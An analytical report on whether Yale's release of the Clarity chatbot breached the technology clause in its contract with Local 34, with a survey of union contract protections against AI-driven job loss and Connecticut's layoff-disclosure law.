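A report on administrative workers from Columbia University's school of public affairs (Columbia SIPA, 2026) cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, which found that AI is more likely to bring intensified work, monitoring or partial automation to entry-level roles than outright job loss. Researchers who interview current employees will hear about the extra work, but they cannot interview people the employer never hired. Surveys of staff have the same limitation. In a survey reported by the staff union PSC-CUNY, 45 percent of respondents at the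 City University of New York worried that they or their colleagues could lose their jobs because of AI, but that figure does not measure actual job losses.

The American studies' finding about age is the hardest to apply to Yale, because Local 34's new members are not all in their early twenties and a clinic may prefer a receptionist with ten years' experience. But Yale pays newer staff in yearly steps, so its payroll records should show how many people joined each kind of job each year. If the studies apply to Yale, the number of staff on the lowest steps should have fallen fastest in jobs that consist mainly of writing and answering routine questions. If the budget is the main cause, that number should have fallen at a similar rate in clinics and laboratories with comparable finances.

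## Whether Yale broke the contract's technology clause

Local 34 can win its grievance without proving that AI shrank its membership. The technology clause depends mainly on how Yale could have expected a new tool to affect people's jobs, and one of Yale's duties under it applies even to tools that don't change any job much. Yale probably broke the clause if it released Clarity without first meeting with the union about it. The union's better-known claim, that Yale owed it 90 days' notice, is harder to win because Yale promised only to try to give that much notice.

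### What the clause covers

The "Agreement on Technological Change" takes up a single page of the 2022 agreement between Yale University and UNITE HERE Locals 34 and 35. It defines technology broadly, to include the use of machines such as computers, robots and tablets, as well as automation, software, applications and "other scientific advancements". Clarity is software, so it falls under this definition.

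The main duties apply only if Yale plans to introduce a technology that "may reasonably be expected to result in" at least one of four consequences:

- a reduction or displacement of staff;
- substantial changes in a staff member's job;
- substantial changes in the nature of the work in a job classification, which is a group of jobs that share one general description;
- new types of union work that need new classifications and descriptions.

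The parties also listed factors to consider in deciding whether a change is "substantial". These include a significant rise or fall in workload, significant changes in how people do the work, significant changes in the knowledge, skills and ability it takes, new educational or certification requirements, and whether the work is new to the bargaining unit. The parties did not say how many of these factors a change has to meet. If they disagreed, the question could go to arbitration, in which an outsider whom both sides accept makes a binding decision on a grievance.

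One changed job can be enough, because the clause refers to "a Staff Member's job" in the singular. A reduction in staff doesn't have to be substantial, but it would be harder for Local 34 to prove. Yale could argue that "reduction or displacement of Staff Members" means people losing their jobs rather than posts staying empty, and it could also point to its budget cuts. The union would do better to rely on changes to particular jobs.

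### Notice, meetings and effects bargaining

Suppose Yale planned to release a tool on 1 December 2024 and expected it to change clerical jobs substantially. Under the clause, Yale would try to notify Local 34 by 2 September, 90 days earlier.

After that, the union has to request a meeting. Yale would then have to demonstrate the tool and explain its purpose, when it would arrive, how much work it would take to set up, and what consequences Yale expected or intended for staff. The discussions could be subject to a confidentiality agreement.

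If the union then made a written request, Yale would have to engage in effects bargaining, which is negotiation over how a management decision affects workers but not over the decision itself. The two sides could discuss retraining, workloads or who is responsible when the tool gives a wrong answer. If they failed to agree, Yale could still release the tool. Local 34 could file a grievance and take it to arbitration, but only over the effects on employees and the appropriate remedy.

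Notice matters because the union cannot ask for a meeting about a tool it has never heard of.

The last paragraph of the clause covers "significant new technology with broad application" that affects staff in several parts of Yale but has none of the four consequences. The parties gave two examples, the timekeeping and finance programs from the software company Workday. Before introducing such a technology, Yale must meet the union to discuss it and its impact on the bargaining unit. Yale must also train staff who use the technology or whose work it affects. This duty is weaker, with no 90-day period, demonstration or effects bargaining. But Yale promised to hold the meeting, not just to try, and the union does not have to request it.

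### The union's claim and the grievance

In its report, UNITE HERE Local 34 says Yale "violated a legal duty to involve clerical and technical workers" by rushing to implement AI. Deminne reports a more specific claim, that Yale never gave the union the 90 days' notice "required" under the 2022 agreement. Neither description quite matches the clause. Yale promised only to "endeavor" to give notice, so "required" is too strong, and a duty to "involve" workers sounds more like a reference to the meetings than to the notice.

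Deminne wrote on 15 October 2026 that the union had filed a grievance and that it might go to arbitration. Neither side appears to have published the grievance, its filing date or the remedy the union wants. It is therefore unclear whether the complaint is about Clarity's release in late 2024, its later use in particular offices, or both.

The filing date could decide part of the case. Union contracts usually set a deadline for grievances, often a few weeks after the union learns of the problem. Local 34 asked its members about AI in March 2025, so it knew by then that some offices might be using it. If the union waited until 2026 to file, Yale could argue that it was too late to challenge the original release. The union could reply that each planned use of AI in an office was a new breach, or that it could not have known how jobs would change before they changed.

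If the contract ends in January, the union should still be able to take the grievance to arbitration, because American labour law usually allows this for disputes about events that happened while a contract was in force. The two sides could also settle the grievance as part of the next contract, with the union withdrawing it in return for a stronger clause.

### Whether Yale could have expected Clarity to change jobs

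Yale's best argument would be that in late 2024 it had no way to predict how thousands of people would use Clarity, a general chatbot with no set role in anyone's job. Even in March 2025, 71 percent of the people who answered the union's survey did not report AI or automation in their departments. Yale could also say that what happened later does not show what it should have foreseen.

Yale could also argue from the wording that it owes notice only when it is certain of a technology's effects. The clause begins with technology that "may reasonably be expected" to have specified consequences, but the notice paragraph refers to a change that "will result in" them. The union could answer that nobody can be certain what a tool will do 90 days before its release, so this reading would make the notice duty almost useless. The notice paragraph also refers back to the consequences listed at the start,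 which suggests that the parties intended the same test. An arbitrator would probably side with the union on this point, because arbitrators generally avoid readings that leave a provision without effect.

The union's best argument is that the effect on clerical work was easy to foresee. By late 2024 ChatGPT had been available for about two years, and people commonly used it to write letters and summarise documents, which many clerical workers spend much of their day doing. Yale also later encouraged AI use across the campus. For the clause to apply, Yale needed only to expect a substantial change in one of some 4,000 union jobs.

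Local 34 may have a stronger case about 2025 than about Clarity's release. The clause defines technological change as including "the use of" software, which could cover more than buying or launching it. If an office plans to give AI a kind of work that a union member used to do, the union could argue that this is a separate technological change that needs its own notice. By 2025 managers had some experience with Clarity and a better idea of which tasks it could take over.

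Yale could reply that the parties can't have meant to require 90 days' notice every time a manager finds a new use for a chatbot. That is a good objection to applying the clause to casual experiments, but it is less convincing when a department deliberately reorganises its work around AI.

### Whether voluntary use matters

If AI use is voluntary, as Yale says, the university can argue that introducing Clarity changed nobody's job. A worker who used it to draft emails chose to work differently and could stop at any time. The Workday programs in the clause were presumably not optional, since employees can't choose how to record their hours.

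But the clause does not mention whether staff have to use a technology. It depends on what the technology may result in, and an optional tool can change a job substantially if enough people use it. It can also change the job of someone who never uses it. The parties seem to have recognised this, because the training duty covers staff "impacted by or using" a technology. Tamera Sternberger, the programme coordinator in the Office of Development, lost her drafting work because her managers used AI, so being free not to use it herself would not have helped her.

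Voluntary use is more relevant to what Yale could have expected in 2024. People usually take up an optional tool more slowly than a required one, so Yale had less reason to expect large changes. This helps Yale only if managers treated Clarity as optional, which the union disputes.

### What "endeavor" requires

Yale made a firmer promise elsewhere in the same agreement. If the library plans to contract out work on its special collections backlog, it "will provide advance notice of not less than 90 days", except in an emergency or other extenuating circumstances. For new technology, Yale "will endeavor to give" the union at least 90 days' notice. Arbitrators normally assume that different words in a contract have different meanings, so Yale can argue that it never guaranteed 90 days' notice and that failing to give it is not in itself a breach.

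The union can answer that Yale still had to try. If Yale had given 60 days' notice because a supplier delivered the software early, it would probably have kept its promise. But the union says Yale gave no 90-day notice, and Deminne does not mention a shorter one. Yale committed the money for its AI programme in August 2024 and released Clarity late that year, so it should have had time to write to Local 34. If Yale sent nothing and cannot name an obstacle, it will struggle to show that it tried.

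Yale's most likely explanation is that it did not think the clause applied. If that is true, the word "endeavor" does little to help Yale, because it protects an employer that tried to give notice and fell short. The argument about notice would again depend on whether Yale could have expected Clarity to change workers' jobs.

Even if Yale is right that Clarity was unlikely to have any of the four consequences, Clarity looks like the kind of widely used technology covered by the clause's last paragraph, which required Yale to meet the union before introducing it. Yale could say that an optional chatbot was not "significant", or that it did not affect staff in the way a timekeeping system does. Both points are difficult to argue because Yale made Clarity available across the university and then encouraged people to use AI.

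It is not publicly known whether Yale and Local 34 met about Clarity before its release. If they did not, Yale probably broke the clause, whether or not it expected jobs to change. Yale's position is much stronger if they did meet, which a calendar entry or minutes could prove.

### The lost drafting work in the Office of Development

Sternberger says at least half of her job changed when her managers began drafting with AI in autumn 2025. The table compares her account with the points the parties agreed to consider.

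| Point to consider | Sternberger's account | Evidence of a substantial change? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant rise or fall in workload | Less writing and more event work, with an unclear effect on the total | Unclear |
| Significant change in how people do the work | Managers use AI for text that she used to draft and revise over several weeks | Yes |
| Work new to the bargaining unit | Event logistics, which other members probably did already | Probably not |
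| New education or certification requirements | None mentioned | No |
| Significant change in knowledge, skills and ability | From writing and editing to moving equipment and setting up rooms | Yes |

If her account is accurate, an arbitrator would probably find that her job changed substantially. Losing half of her work to a different method is a large change, and the clause doesn't require every point on the list to apply. Yale could challenge her account with her job description or old drafts showing that she wrote less than she remembers.

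Yale could also say that her managers reorganised the work, as the contract allows, and happened to use AI. But without AI, they would have been much less likely to take on weeks of drafting. Calling the change a reorganisation might not help Yale much anyway, because the contract's 21-day process for discussing changed assignments also starts with notice to the union.

It is less certain that Yale could have expected this change. In late 2024, Yale would have had difficulty predicting that managers would take over one programme coordinator's writing. But another worker in the same office says AI use was already mandatory for them by April 2025, at least four months before Sternberger's work changed. That left enough time for 90 days' notice. Sternberger's case therefore supports a complaint about how the Office of Development adopted AI in 2025 better than it supports one about Clarity's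 release.

If Yale had given notice, Local 34 could have asked to bargain over the effects of the change before she lost the work. The union might have asked Yale to give her a share of the drafting, train her for another writing job, or promise that the new duties would not lower her pay grade. Yale could have refused all of these requests and gone ahead, leaving the union to take the effects to arbitration.

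### What federal law adds

The National Labor Relations Act separately requires employers to bargain with unions over pay, hours and working conditions. In a paper that discusses AI, the Teamsters (2018), a large American union, noted that the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the act, had already faced disputes over bargaining on automation, robotics and mechanisation.

The Supreme Court has left many large business decisions to employers. In *Fibreboard* (1964), it held that a company had to bargain before replacing its maintenance workers with a contractor's employees. But in an influential separate opinion, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the ruling should not create a duty to bargain over decisions such as investing in labour-saving machinery. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the Court held that a company did not have to bargain over closing part of its business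 for economic reasons, but did have to bargain over the effects on employees, early enough for the talks to be meaningful.

Yale's technology clause separates decisions from effects in much the same way, and adds a notice period, a demonstration and arbitration. If an arbitrator reads the clause narrowly, Yale might still have a duty under federal law to bargain over AI's effects on working conditions. Yale could argue that Local 34 gave up any wider right when it agreed to the clause. The NLRB made such arguments easier for employers to win in 2019 and harder again in December 2024.

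A union that believes an employer has refused to bargain can file a charge with the board. The NLRB's *01 CA 117776*, a case record, lists an earlier charge by Local 35 accusing Yale of repudiating or changing their contract. A charge is only an accusation. A union normally has six months from when it learns of the problem to file one, so by October 2026 it was probably too late for a new charge about Clarity's release or the changes Sternberger described. Even when a charge is on time, the board often waits for an arbitrator to rule if the contract covers the dispute.

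The act may be more useful to Local 34 for getting evidence. An employer generally has to give a union the information it needs to bargain or pursue a grievance. The union could ask for Yale's planning documents for Clarity, including any estimates of the staff time it would save. If those documents contained predictions of large changes in clerical work, Yale would find it very hard to argue that nobody could have expected them. If they described a research and teaching tool with little role in offices, they would support Yale's defence.

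### What an arbitrator could order

An arbitrator could not order Yale to scrap Clarity, because the parties left that decision to Yale. The most likely remedy is a ruling that Yale broke the clause and an order to meet the union, demonstrate the technology and bargain over its effects now. Yale might object that a missed notice or meeting is not an "effect" and so cannot go to arbitration. The union could answer that the limit on arbitration covers only the decision to introduce the technology, not Yale's failure to follow the agreed steps.

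Compensation would probably be small. Arbitrators usually try to put workers in the position they would have been in without the breach, and Sternberger still has a job and has not reported a pay cut. A worker who lost pay because of a change, or whose manager disciplined her for an AI error, would have a clearer claim. An arbitrator is unlikely to order Yale to refill empty posts, because Local 34 would have to show that AI caused the vacancies, and Yale would argue that staffing levels are its own decision.

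Giving Sternberger her drafting back would be more contentious. The union could call the loss of that work an effect of the technology, while Yale could say that returning it would reverse the decision to use AI. The clause lets Yale go ahead if the two sides cannot agree, which implies that they should negotiate first, so the union might also ask for a pause. An arbitrator might delay a planned use of AI in one office for that reason, but would be much less likely to suspend Clarity across the university two years after its release.

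A ruling on what counts as a technological change could help Local 34 more than compensation would. If a department's planned use of AI counts, Yale would have to try to give notice whenever an office expected its plan to change someone's job substantially. If only a tool's original release counts, the clause would offer little protection against new uses of a chatbot Yale already has.

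## What contract limits on AI can and cannot do

Most of the AI guardrails that American unions have won would not protect a clerical job after its holder retires. Notice clauses give a union time to respond, and layoff bans protect current employees, but an employer can usually honour both and still leave a retiree's job unfilled. A duty to refill jobs addresses vacancies directly, and Yale already has one for Local 35, although the two sides have argued over what it means.

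### Ten clerks and two retirements

Suppose an office has ten clerks who each work 37.5 hours a week. Two retire and the manager doesn't replace them, which leaves 75 hours of work a week to cover. AI takes over 45 of those hours, mostly memos, routine emails and looking things up, which are among the tasks that UNITE HERE Local 34 says AI has already changed at Yale. The other 30 hours fall to the eight remaining clerks, so each has 3.75 more hours of work a week, an increase of 10%.

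The staff in this office now have 330 hours of work and 300 hours to do it in. One new clerk would raise the available time to 337.5 hours, which is enough. Two would restore the office to its old size and leave 45 hours to spare. A clause meant to prevent overwork would therefore justify one hire, while a clause meant to preserve union jobs would require two.

| Type of clause | Does it apply to this office? | Posts it would refill |
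|---|---|---|
| Notice | Yes, if the employer expects AI to change the clerks' jobs | None |
| Discussion | Yes, if someone raises the matter | None |
| Worker's consent | Yes, for the eight who stay | None directly |
| Union's consent | Yes, before AI arrives | None directly |
| Ban on AI layoffs | No, because the employer laid nobody off | None |
| Workload limit | Yes, if it caps hours or duties | Probably one |
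| Duty to refill | Yes, whatever the cause of the vacancy | Two |
| Retraining | Yes, for the eight who stay | None |
| Limits on monitoring and discipline | Only if the employer uses AI to watch or judge the clerks | None |

### Notice and information

A notice clause is most useful if it takes effect before the employer decides. *Resource Guide for Addressing AI in Higher Education*, by Kresge, Rader and colleagues, collects wording from existing contracts for university unions to copy. In one Teamsters contract, the employer agrees to notify the union "when a major technology change is being considered". The union may then suggest alternatives and ask for seats on the committee that designs or introduces the technology. Yale's technology clause takes effect later, once Yale plans to introduce a technology.

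A single notice also works poorly for a chatbot, because people keep finding new uses for it after its release. A United Auto Workers (UAW) contract in the same guide addresses this with meetings twice a year. The company must tell the union about any uses of AI it is considering, how they would affect union members and what data it plans to collect. In the office of ten, such a meeting might reveal that the manager hoped to run it with eight people. The union would have time to object, but the manager could still go ahead.

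UNITE HERE had already negotiated technology terms with Marriott in 2018, when about 7,700 of the company's workers went on strike in eight American cities. The settlements varied by city, but the terms reported at the time included about five months' notice of new technology, negotiation over its effects and training for affected workers. That notice was longer and firmer than Yale's promise to try to give 90 days. Like Yale, Marriott kept the right to decide whether to buy the technology.

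Notice is more useful if the union can also see the employer's documents. Heartland Community College in Illinois agreed to such a term with its faculty in 2025, according to a toolkit by the American Federation of Teachers (AFT, 2026). The wording quoted in the toolkit lets a joint committee ask for "vendor contracts, intended functions, data collection protocols" and likely effects on faculty roles. A clerical union with this right could find out whether an office had bought software to save staff time. Without it, the union would have to request the same documents under federal labour law, probably after a dispute had begun.

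### Discussion

Universities have more often agreed to talk about AI than to limit it. Brown must notify its postdoctoral researchers' union of AI policies that affect working conditions and discuss them at regular meetings. Oregon State and its faculty union agreed to a joint committee of at least six members, half from each side, that has to meet only once a year. AFT lists both terms among its "recent contract wins".

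The same list includes a 2025 agreement for librarians at Miami University in Ohio. Under it, a committee of managers and union members will discuss how to review AI's impact, and the university "may also consider" guidelines the committee proposes. The faculty and librarians' union there, the Faculty Alliance of Miami (FAM), had wanted more. FAM's undated appeal, *AI Protections are Crucial for Student Learning*, asked the university not to replace or evaluate the union's members with generative AI, and to notify the union of planned uses that affected teaching or research. The university had rejected the proposal twice. The passage AFT quotes from the librarians' agreement includes none of these three protections.

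Harvard has offered its graduate workers even less. Under its undated *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence*, which it appears to have presented in July 2026, the university "is entitled to implement and utilize AI in its sole discretion". The union could raise concerns at a Union Management Committee. Harvard would discuss any use of AI that directly affected members' working conditions and bargain over its effects "to the extent required by the National Labor Relations Act", which it would have to do anyway. In exchange, the union would withdraw its own proposal on AI.

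The memo doesn't name the union, but it almost certainly concerns the Harvard Graduate Students Union (HGSU-UAW), which represents about 3,900 student workers. Harvard's full contract proposal to HGSU-UAW in June 2026 included an article on a Union Management Committee (Harvard University, 2026). The committee would meet once a semester, or more often if both sides agreed, but its meetings "shall not constitute nor be used for the purpose of negotiations". HGSU-UAW members could therefore complain about AI there but not bargain over it.

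In its *Bargaining updates* (2026), HGSU reported that Harvard had "finally put something on paper" about AI, but replied that "a discussion forum is not the same as enforceable protections" and added, "We are not accepting it yet." As a gesture of good faith, the union withdrew its AI wording from the article on intellectual property, which the two sides settled on 16 July. It therefore conceded part of what Harvard wanted without getting an enforceable protection in return.

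There is no evidence that anyone has signed the memo, and it cannot be in force yet because it would last only as long as a contract that doesn't exist. The union went on strike on 27 October. *Harvard Academic Workers Call Off Strike* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the graduate workers had agreed to mediation by 20 November. Harvard University's status page, *Harvard Graduate Students Union (HGSU-UAW)* (2026), still showed negotiations under way on 24 November. The strikers' top priorities were harassment protections, pay and the rights of non-citizen workers, and AI was not among them.

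Harvard had already used nearly the same text in its *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (4 August 2025), which refers to a "Labor Management Committee" and to "Employees" rather than "Union members". The 2025 memo was probably meant for another Harvard union, since HGSU treated the 2026 memo as the first written offer it had received. If so, Harvard has offered at least two unions a right to discuss AI on condition that they drop their demands for limits on it.

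Signing such a memo could leave a union worse off than having no AI clause. The American Association of University Professors' *Examples of Memoranda of Understanding* (2026) warns that leaving AI to a joint committee can lead to the "potential waiver of bargaining rights" over new technology. An employer could argue that by accepting the words "sole discretion", a union had given up any right to bargain over the decision to use AI. Harvard's memo does preserve bargaining over the effects of that decision. In the office of ten, the union could ask at the next meeting why two desks were empty, but the employer would have to discuss the matter only if it accepted that AI was affecting the clerks who stayed.

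### Consent

Librarians, archivists and museum staff at the University of Michigan won a contract for 2025 to 2029 that leaves the appropriate use of AI in their work to their own "independent professional judgement, expertise, or discretion", according to the passage that AFT quotes. The same right would help Yale workers who feel pressed to use Clarity, because a clerk could do a task by hand even if her manager kept recommending a chatbot. The Michigan contract also requires the employer to get a worker's written consent before using AI to imitate their voice or likeness.

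If all eight clerks in the example refused to use AI, they would have to work the full 75 hours themselves, more than nine extra hours each. The manager would find it much harder to leave both posts empty. But the clerks would have to work those hours until she gave in, and she could use AI to write the memos herself, as Tamera Sternberger's managers did with donor appeals.

A union can also seek a collective say in decisions about technology. Kresge and colleagues quote an agreement in which an air traffic controllers' union and its employer set up a joint group to "make decisions collaboratively" about a program called the Spacing Efficiency Tool. Their guide goes further for universities, proposing an elected board of faculty, staff and students with a veto over buying and introducing educational technology. No university in the guide has accepted such a term.

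A veto would prevent AI from taking over the 45 hours if the union used it in time. But an employer that is short of money could still decline to replace the two clerks, leaving the other eight with even more work. Because a veto alone gives a union no control over the number of jobs, the union might agree to the software in return for a promise to hire.

### Bans on layoffs caused by AI

In 2026, Eastern Illinois University and its union, University Professionals of Illinois, agreed on a ban that Local 34 might at first find attractive. According to AFT, the university may not eliminate union jobs "through layoffs", or reduce the level of anyone's appointment, "as a direct result of utilizing new or existing GenAI tools". The words "new or existing" are valuable because they cover tools the university already has, such as an old chatbot that it finds a new use for. Yale's technology clause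 is less clear about existing tools.

The words "through layoffs" remove much of the ban's protection against what Local 34 calls passive automation. In the office of ten, the two clerks left voluntarily, so the ban would not apply even if the manager wrote in an email that AI was the only reason she had not replaced them. It would apply if she dismissed one of the remaining eight because of AI. That might reassure the clerks, but it would also give the manager a reason to wait for the next retirement instead of dismissing anyone.

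Teachers in St. Paul, Minnesota, sought broader wording. AFT's *Bargaining for the future* reports that their union wanted to stop the district from using AI to "eliminate or reduce the positions, hours or compensation" of its members. The word "positions" might have covered vacant posts. The district agreed only not to "eliminate bargaining unit members" as an immediate and predictable effect of introducing AI. It can therefore leave a post empty when a teacher retires, because a retired teacher is no longer a member.

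The union knew this when it settled. Its president, Leah VanDassor, had raised the issue after the district's human resources director said she couldn't promise that AI would not lead to job cuts. "That's not great, but this is where we could get to," VanDassor said of the final wording, which she hopes to improve next time. The two versions show that the district could accept a limit on dismissals but not one on the number of jobs.

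Yale has made a stronger promise to a small group of staff. Its 2022 agreement with UNITE HERE Locals 34 and 35 included terms for an orthopaedic practice in Milford, Connecticut, whose staff could vote to join Local 34. If Yale eliminates jobs there by closing, moving or shrinking the practice, it must give all the affected staff union jobs in the same classification in New Haven or at its West Campus. A similar clause for AI would guarantee a displaced clerk another job, whereas the placement pool gives her only time and help to find one. The clause would still protect employees rather than their positions, and the two retired clerks would not need it.

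### The one-for-one replacement rule

Some contracts reserve work for certain employees. In its 2023–2027 contract with its staff union, the City University of New York (CUNY) agreed that the instructor of record for every course "will be in an Instructional Staff title", as quoted by AFT. The passage does not mention AI, but it prevents CUNY from making a chatbot the instructor. A similar clause for clerical workers might reserve the drafting of donor appeals for members of Local 34, and Sternberger could then have kept that work. But the clause would not set how many people do the work. In the office of ten, eight clerks using AI could produce all the memos without violating it.

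Local 35's one-for-one rule does fix the number of jobs. When a member retires or leaves, Yale must hire someone else. The union doesn't have to prove why the person left, whether a machine could do the job or whether Yale is short of money. If this rule covered the office of ten, the manager would have to replace the two clerks who left, even if AI did all 75 hours of their work.

Deciding who counts as a replacement is hard. If a plumber retired from the facilities department and Yale hired a custodian, the number of union jobs would stay the same, but the department would have one fewer plumber. Yale and Local 35's dispute over the facilities department was partly about this question. Neither side appears to have published the result of the talks planned for April 2023.

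Yale and UNITE HERE Locals 34 and 35 also attached a list of open positions to the agreement, under the heading of the one-for-one rule. Such a rule needs a starting count, because otherwise Yale could treat a post that had been empty for a year as eliminated while the union still expected Yale to fill it.

A version for Local 34 would need a deadline too. The union has 3,933 members, so at an assumed turnover of 10 percent, about 390 would leave each year. If Yale had six months to replace each of them and used all of it, about 195 posts would be empty at any time. That is more than the 179 members Local 34 has lost since April 2025, so a six-month deadline could permit a decline as large as the one the union complains about. With a 90-day deadline, about 95 posts would be empty.

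### Workloads, retraining and seniority

Kresge and colleagues include protection against "work intensification" among the goals for university unions. In the office of ten, that means protection against the extra 3.75 hours per clerk. A workload limit would force the manager to drop some tasks, pay for more time or hire one person. It would address the complaint of the Local 34 member who told the October rally that she was doing the work of three people. It is also easier to justify to an employer than a one-for-one rule, because staffing needs depend on how much work remains after AI is used.

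Retraining helps the clerks who stay if their tasks have changed, and it can help displaced workers if there are vacancies. One Communications Workers of America contract in the guide pays for two full-time staff, one chosen by each side, to place surplus workers in vacant jobs and recommend training. An employer that is leaving vacancies unfilled has fewer jobs to offer these workers. Training the eight clerks to use AI well might also let the manager do without a ninth.

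Iona University in New York State opened a dining hall in August 2025 with AI ordering kiosks and a shop without checkouts. The workers' union found that automation could lead to arbitrary transfers even when nobody lost a job, according to *Human Rights in a Digital Dining Hall*, an announcement by the Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union. The union's Local 1102 won a three-year agreement that protects seniority when technology changes people's work. The agreement is with the caterer Chartwells, not Iona, and the announcement does not include the agreement's text.

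Of these precedents, Iona's is the most relevant to Local 35, whose members work in Yale's dining halls. A seniority rule could also matter to clerks. If AI took over memo writing in the office of ten and the manager needed someone at the front desk, seniority might decide who moved, but the office would still have two fewer clerks.

### Monitoring and discipline

The St. Paul teachers won stronger protections on discipline than on jobs. AFT reports that their district may not discipline them, transfer them against their will or decline to renew their contracts based solely on AI-generated data or metrics. VanDassor said a human has to be involved. The word "solely" still lets the district use AI output alongside other evidence. The UAW contract in Kresge and colleagues' guide promises more broadly that "the technology will not be used as a punitive tool".

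Neither term clearly covers the worker Local 34 is most worried about, who books the wrong trip because she relied on a chatbot her manager told her to use. Yale would be punishing her for the booking, not for a score AI gave her. She would need a clause that protects people who reasonably rely on a tool their manager told them to use. Yale would give up little by agreeing to this clause if it is confident in Clarity's answers.

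Other university unions are still bargaining over how much control AI should have. In late April 2026, the Rutgers faculty union proposed a contract article on technology that covers members' autonomy, freedom from surveillance and openness about the university's technology. The union was waiting for management's reply, according to *Meeting the Moment* (Paris, 2026). *Professor Claude?* (Franklin, 2026) reported that faculty, graduate and staff unions at the University of Pittsburgh were also seeking AI terms that autumn, with AI teachers and evaluators among their concerns. The Pittsburgh staff talks are the closest parallel to Local 34's, but neither side had announced a settlement by late September.

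Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital, also in Pittsburgh, have already won AI terms, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026). The newspaper linked such contracts to worries about AI in medical decisions. Nurses and teachers can argue that patients and students need a human's judgement. That argument is harder for clerks to make about a travel form, so a clause on staffing would probably help them more than one on professional judgement.

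### Employers' objections

The most obvious objection to a duty to refill jobs is its cost. Replacing both retired clerks would cost $146,000 a year, using the $73,000 assumed earlier for each clerk's pay and related costs. AI now does three-fifths of their work, so about $88,000 of this would pay for time the office no longer needs. An employer can reasonably ask why it should pay for both the software and the people whose work it does.

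Unions can reply that the other $58,000 is the cost of work that people still have to do, and that without a new hire the eight clerks do it for no extra pay. Hiring one clerk would cover that work at half the cost of replacing both. Replacing both would leave some spare time, which could be useful because somebody should check what the AI writes. But a union that insists on it is asking the employer to preserve jobs for their own sake, or for New Haven's, and should expect to give up something in return.

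Employers also want to be free to change their policies. According to HGSU, Harvard refused at one bargaining session to put its own guidelines on immigration enforcement into the graduate workers' contract because it wanted to be able to change them later. That objection is stronger for AI, which can change within months while a contract lasts for years. Even the St. Paul union, which wanted notice, training and support for new tools, found that nobody was sure how to provide them when the tools might be different by the next semester.

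A duty to refill vacant posts avoids part of this problem because it does not depend on what the technology can do. But it limits how an employer can respond to a fall in income. Yale and Local 34 have already addressed that difficulty in one clause, which protects medical billing staff from layoffs through subcontracting unless income from certain patients stops growing. A similar exception could suspend the duty to refill posts in a bad year. Yale's present budget might well qualify, though, so the duty could be suspended just when Yale was leaving the most posts empty.

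The last common objection is that nobody can prove what caused a job to disappear. This is a serious problem for any clause with words like "direct result". In the office of ten, the manager could say, perhaps truthfully, that the budget was tight, that two people happened to retire and that AI only helped the others cope. In a dispute over the meaning of a contract, the union usually has to prove its case, but the employer holds most of the records.

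A union could ask for a clause that shifts the burden of proof to the employer. For example, if an office lost a job within a year of giving AI new work, the employer would have to show that it would have cut the job anyway. Heartland's right to see documents would help in such a dispute. A rule that doesn't depend on cause, like the one-for-one rule, would be simpler. Employers may also accept bans on AI layoffs because it is hard to prove that AI caused a layoff, which makes the bans hard to enforce and means they restrict employers little.

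### Evidence of enforcement

No arbitrator appears to have published a ruling on any of these university AI clauses. Many are too new to have produced one. The National Education Association (NEA) describes the contracts several of its higher education unions have negotiated as recent, and expects more. Unions also tend to announce clauses when they win them. AFT's list gives the wording of each term but not whether anyone has filed a grievance under it.

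The best evidence that contract language on technology can have an effect comes from UNITE HERE's hotel agreements, which include limits on housekeeping software. The union itself is the source for these examples, and they came from bargaining rather than from rulings against employers who broke a promise. Still, they suggest that a duty to negotiate can produce specific rules when a union is strong enough to press for them.

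The wording also determines what a union could enforce. Oregon State's faculty union would have a clear complaint if the committee failed to meet for a year, but none if it met and achieved nothing. A one-for-one rule is easier to check because both sides can count the people on the payroll, but Local 35's dispute shows that even a rule about numbers can lead to years of argument.

A union can also give up grievances in bargaining. Local 34 dropped several claims against Yale over jobs in its clinics as part of the 2022 settlement, according to Yale University and UNITE HERE Locals 34 and 35. Its AI grievance could end the same way, without an arbitrator deciding what Yale's technology clause means.

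### Connecticut's disclosure law

Since 1 October 2026, Senate Bill 5 (SB 5) has required Connecticut employers to say on mass-layoff notices whether the layoffs are related to AI or other technology, but it does not forbid the layoffs.

SB 5 uses the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act to decide who must file. The WARN Act generally requires employers with at least 100 full-time workers to give sixty days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. It counts each worker's "employment loss", which can be a dismissal, a layoff of more than six months or a long, deep cut in hours, but not a "voluntary departure, or retirement".

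The two retired clerks therefore don't count, whatever the manager's reason for not replacing them. Even if 200 clerks retired from 100 similar offices, the employer would not have to file a notice, so it would not have to answer a question about AI.

Even layoffs at Yale could fall outside the act. A mass layoff normally means that at least 500 full-time workers at one site lose their jobs within thirty days, or at least 50 if they make up a third of the workforce there. If Yale's New Haven campus counts as one site, its workforce is large enough that the threshold would be 500. Yale could then lay off 179 clerks in a single day without triggering the act, unless it also closed a whole unit with at least 50 jobs. The act adds together some smaller rounds of layoffs over ninety days, but Local 34's losses happened over a much longer period.

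Where the rule does apply, it relies on the employer's own account. New York State began asking a similar question on its layoff notices in March 2025, and in the first few months no employer said AI was responsible. AI may have caused few large layoffs, or companies may have preferred to give another reason.

Other state laws on AI at work also focus on people who already have jobs. A New York law in AFT's toolkit preserves the rights and benefits of "existing employees" of the state when an agency uses automated decision-making, but future applicants have no such rights or benefits to preserve.

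A contract could cover what SB 5 leaves out. Yale's layoff checklist already includes the question of whether technology has replaced the need for a worker. Yale and Local 34 could agree to answer the same question whenever a union post has been empty for ninety days, and to record who or what is doing the work. Yale would not have to hire anyone, and a manager could still blame the budget, but the union would have a written record for each vacancy, including the two in the office of ten.
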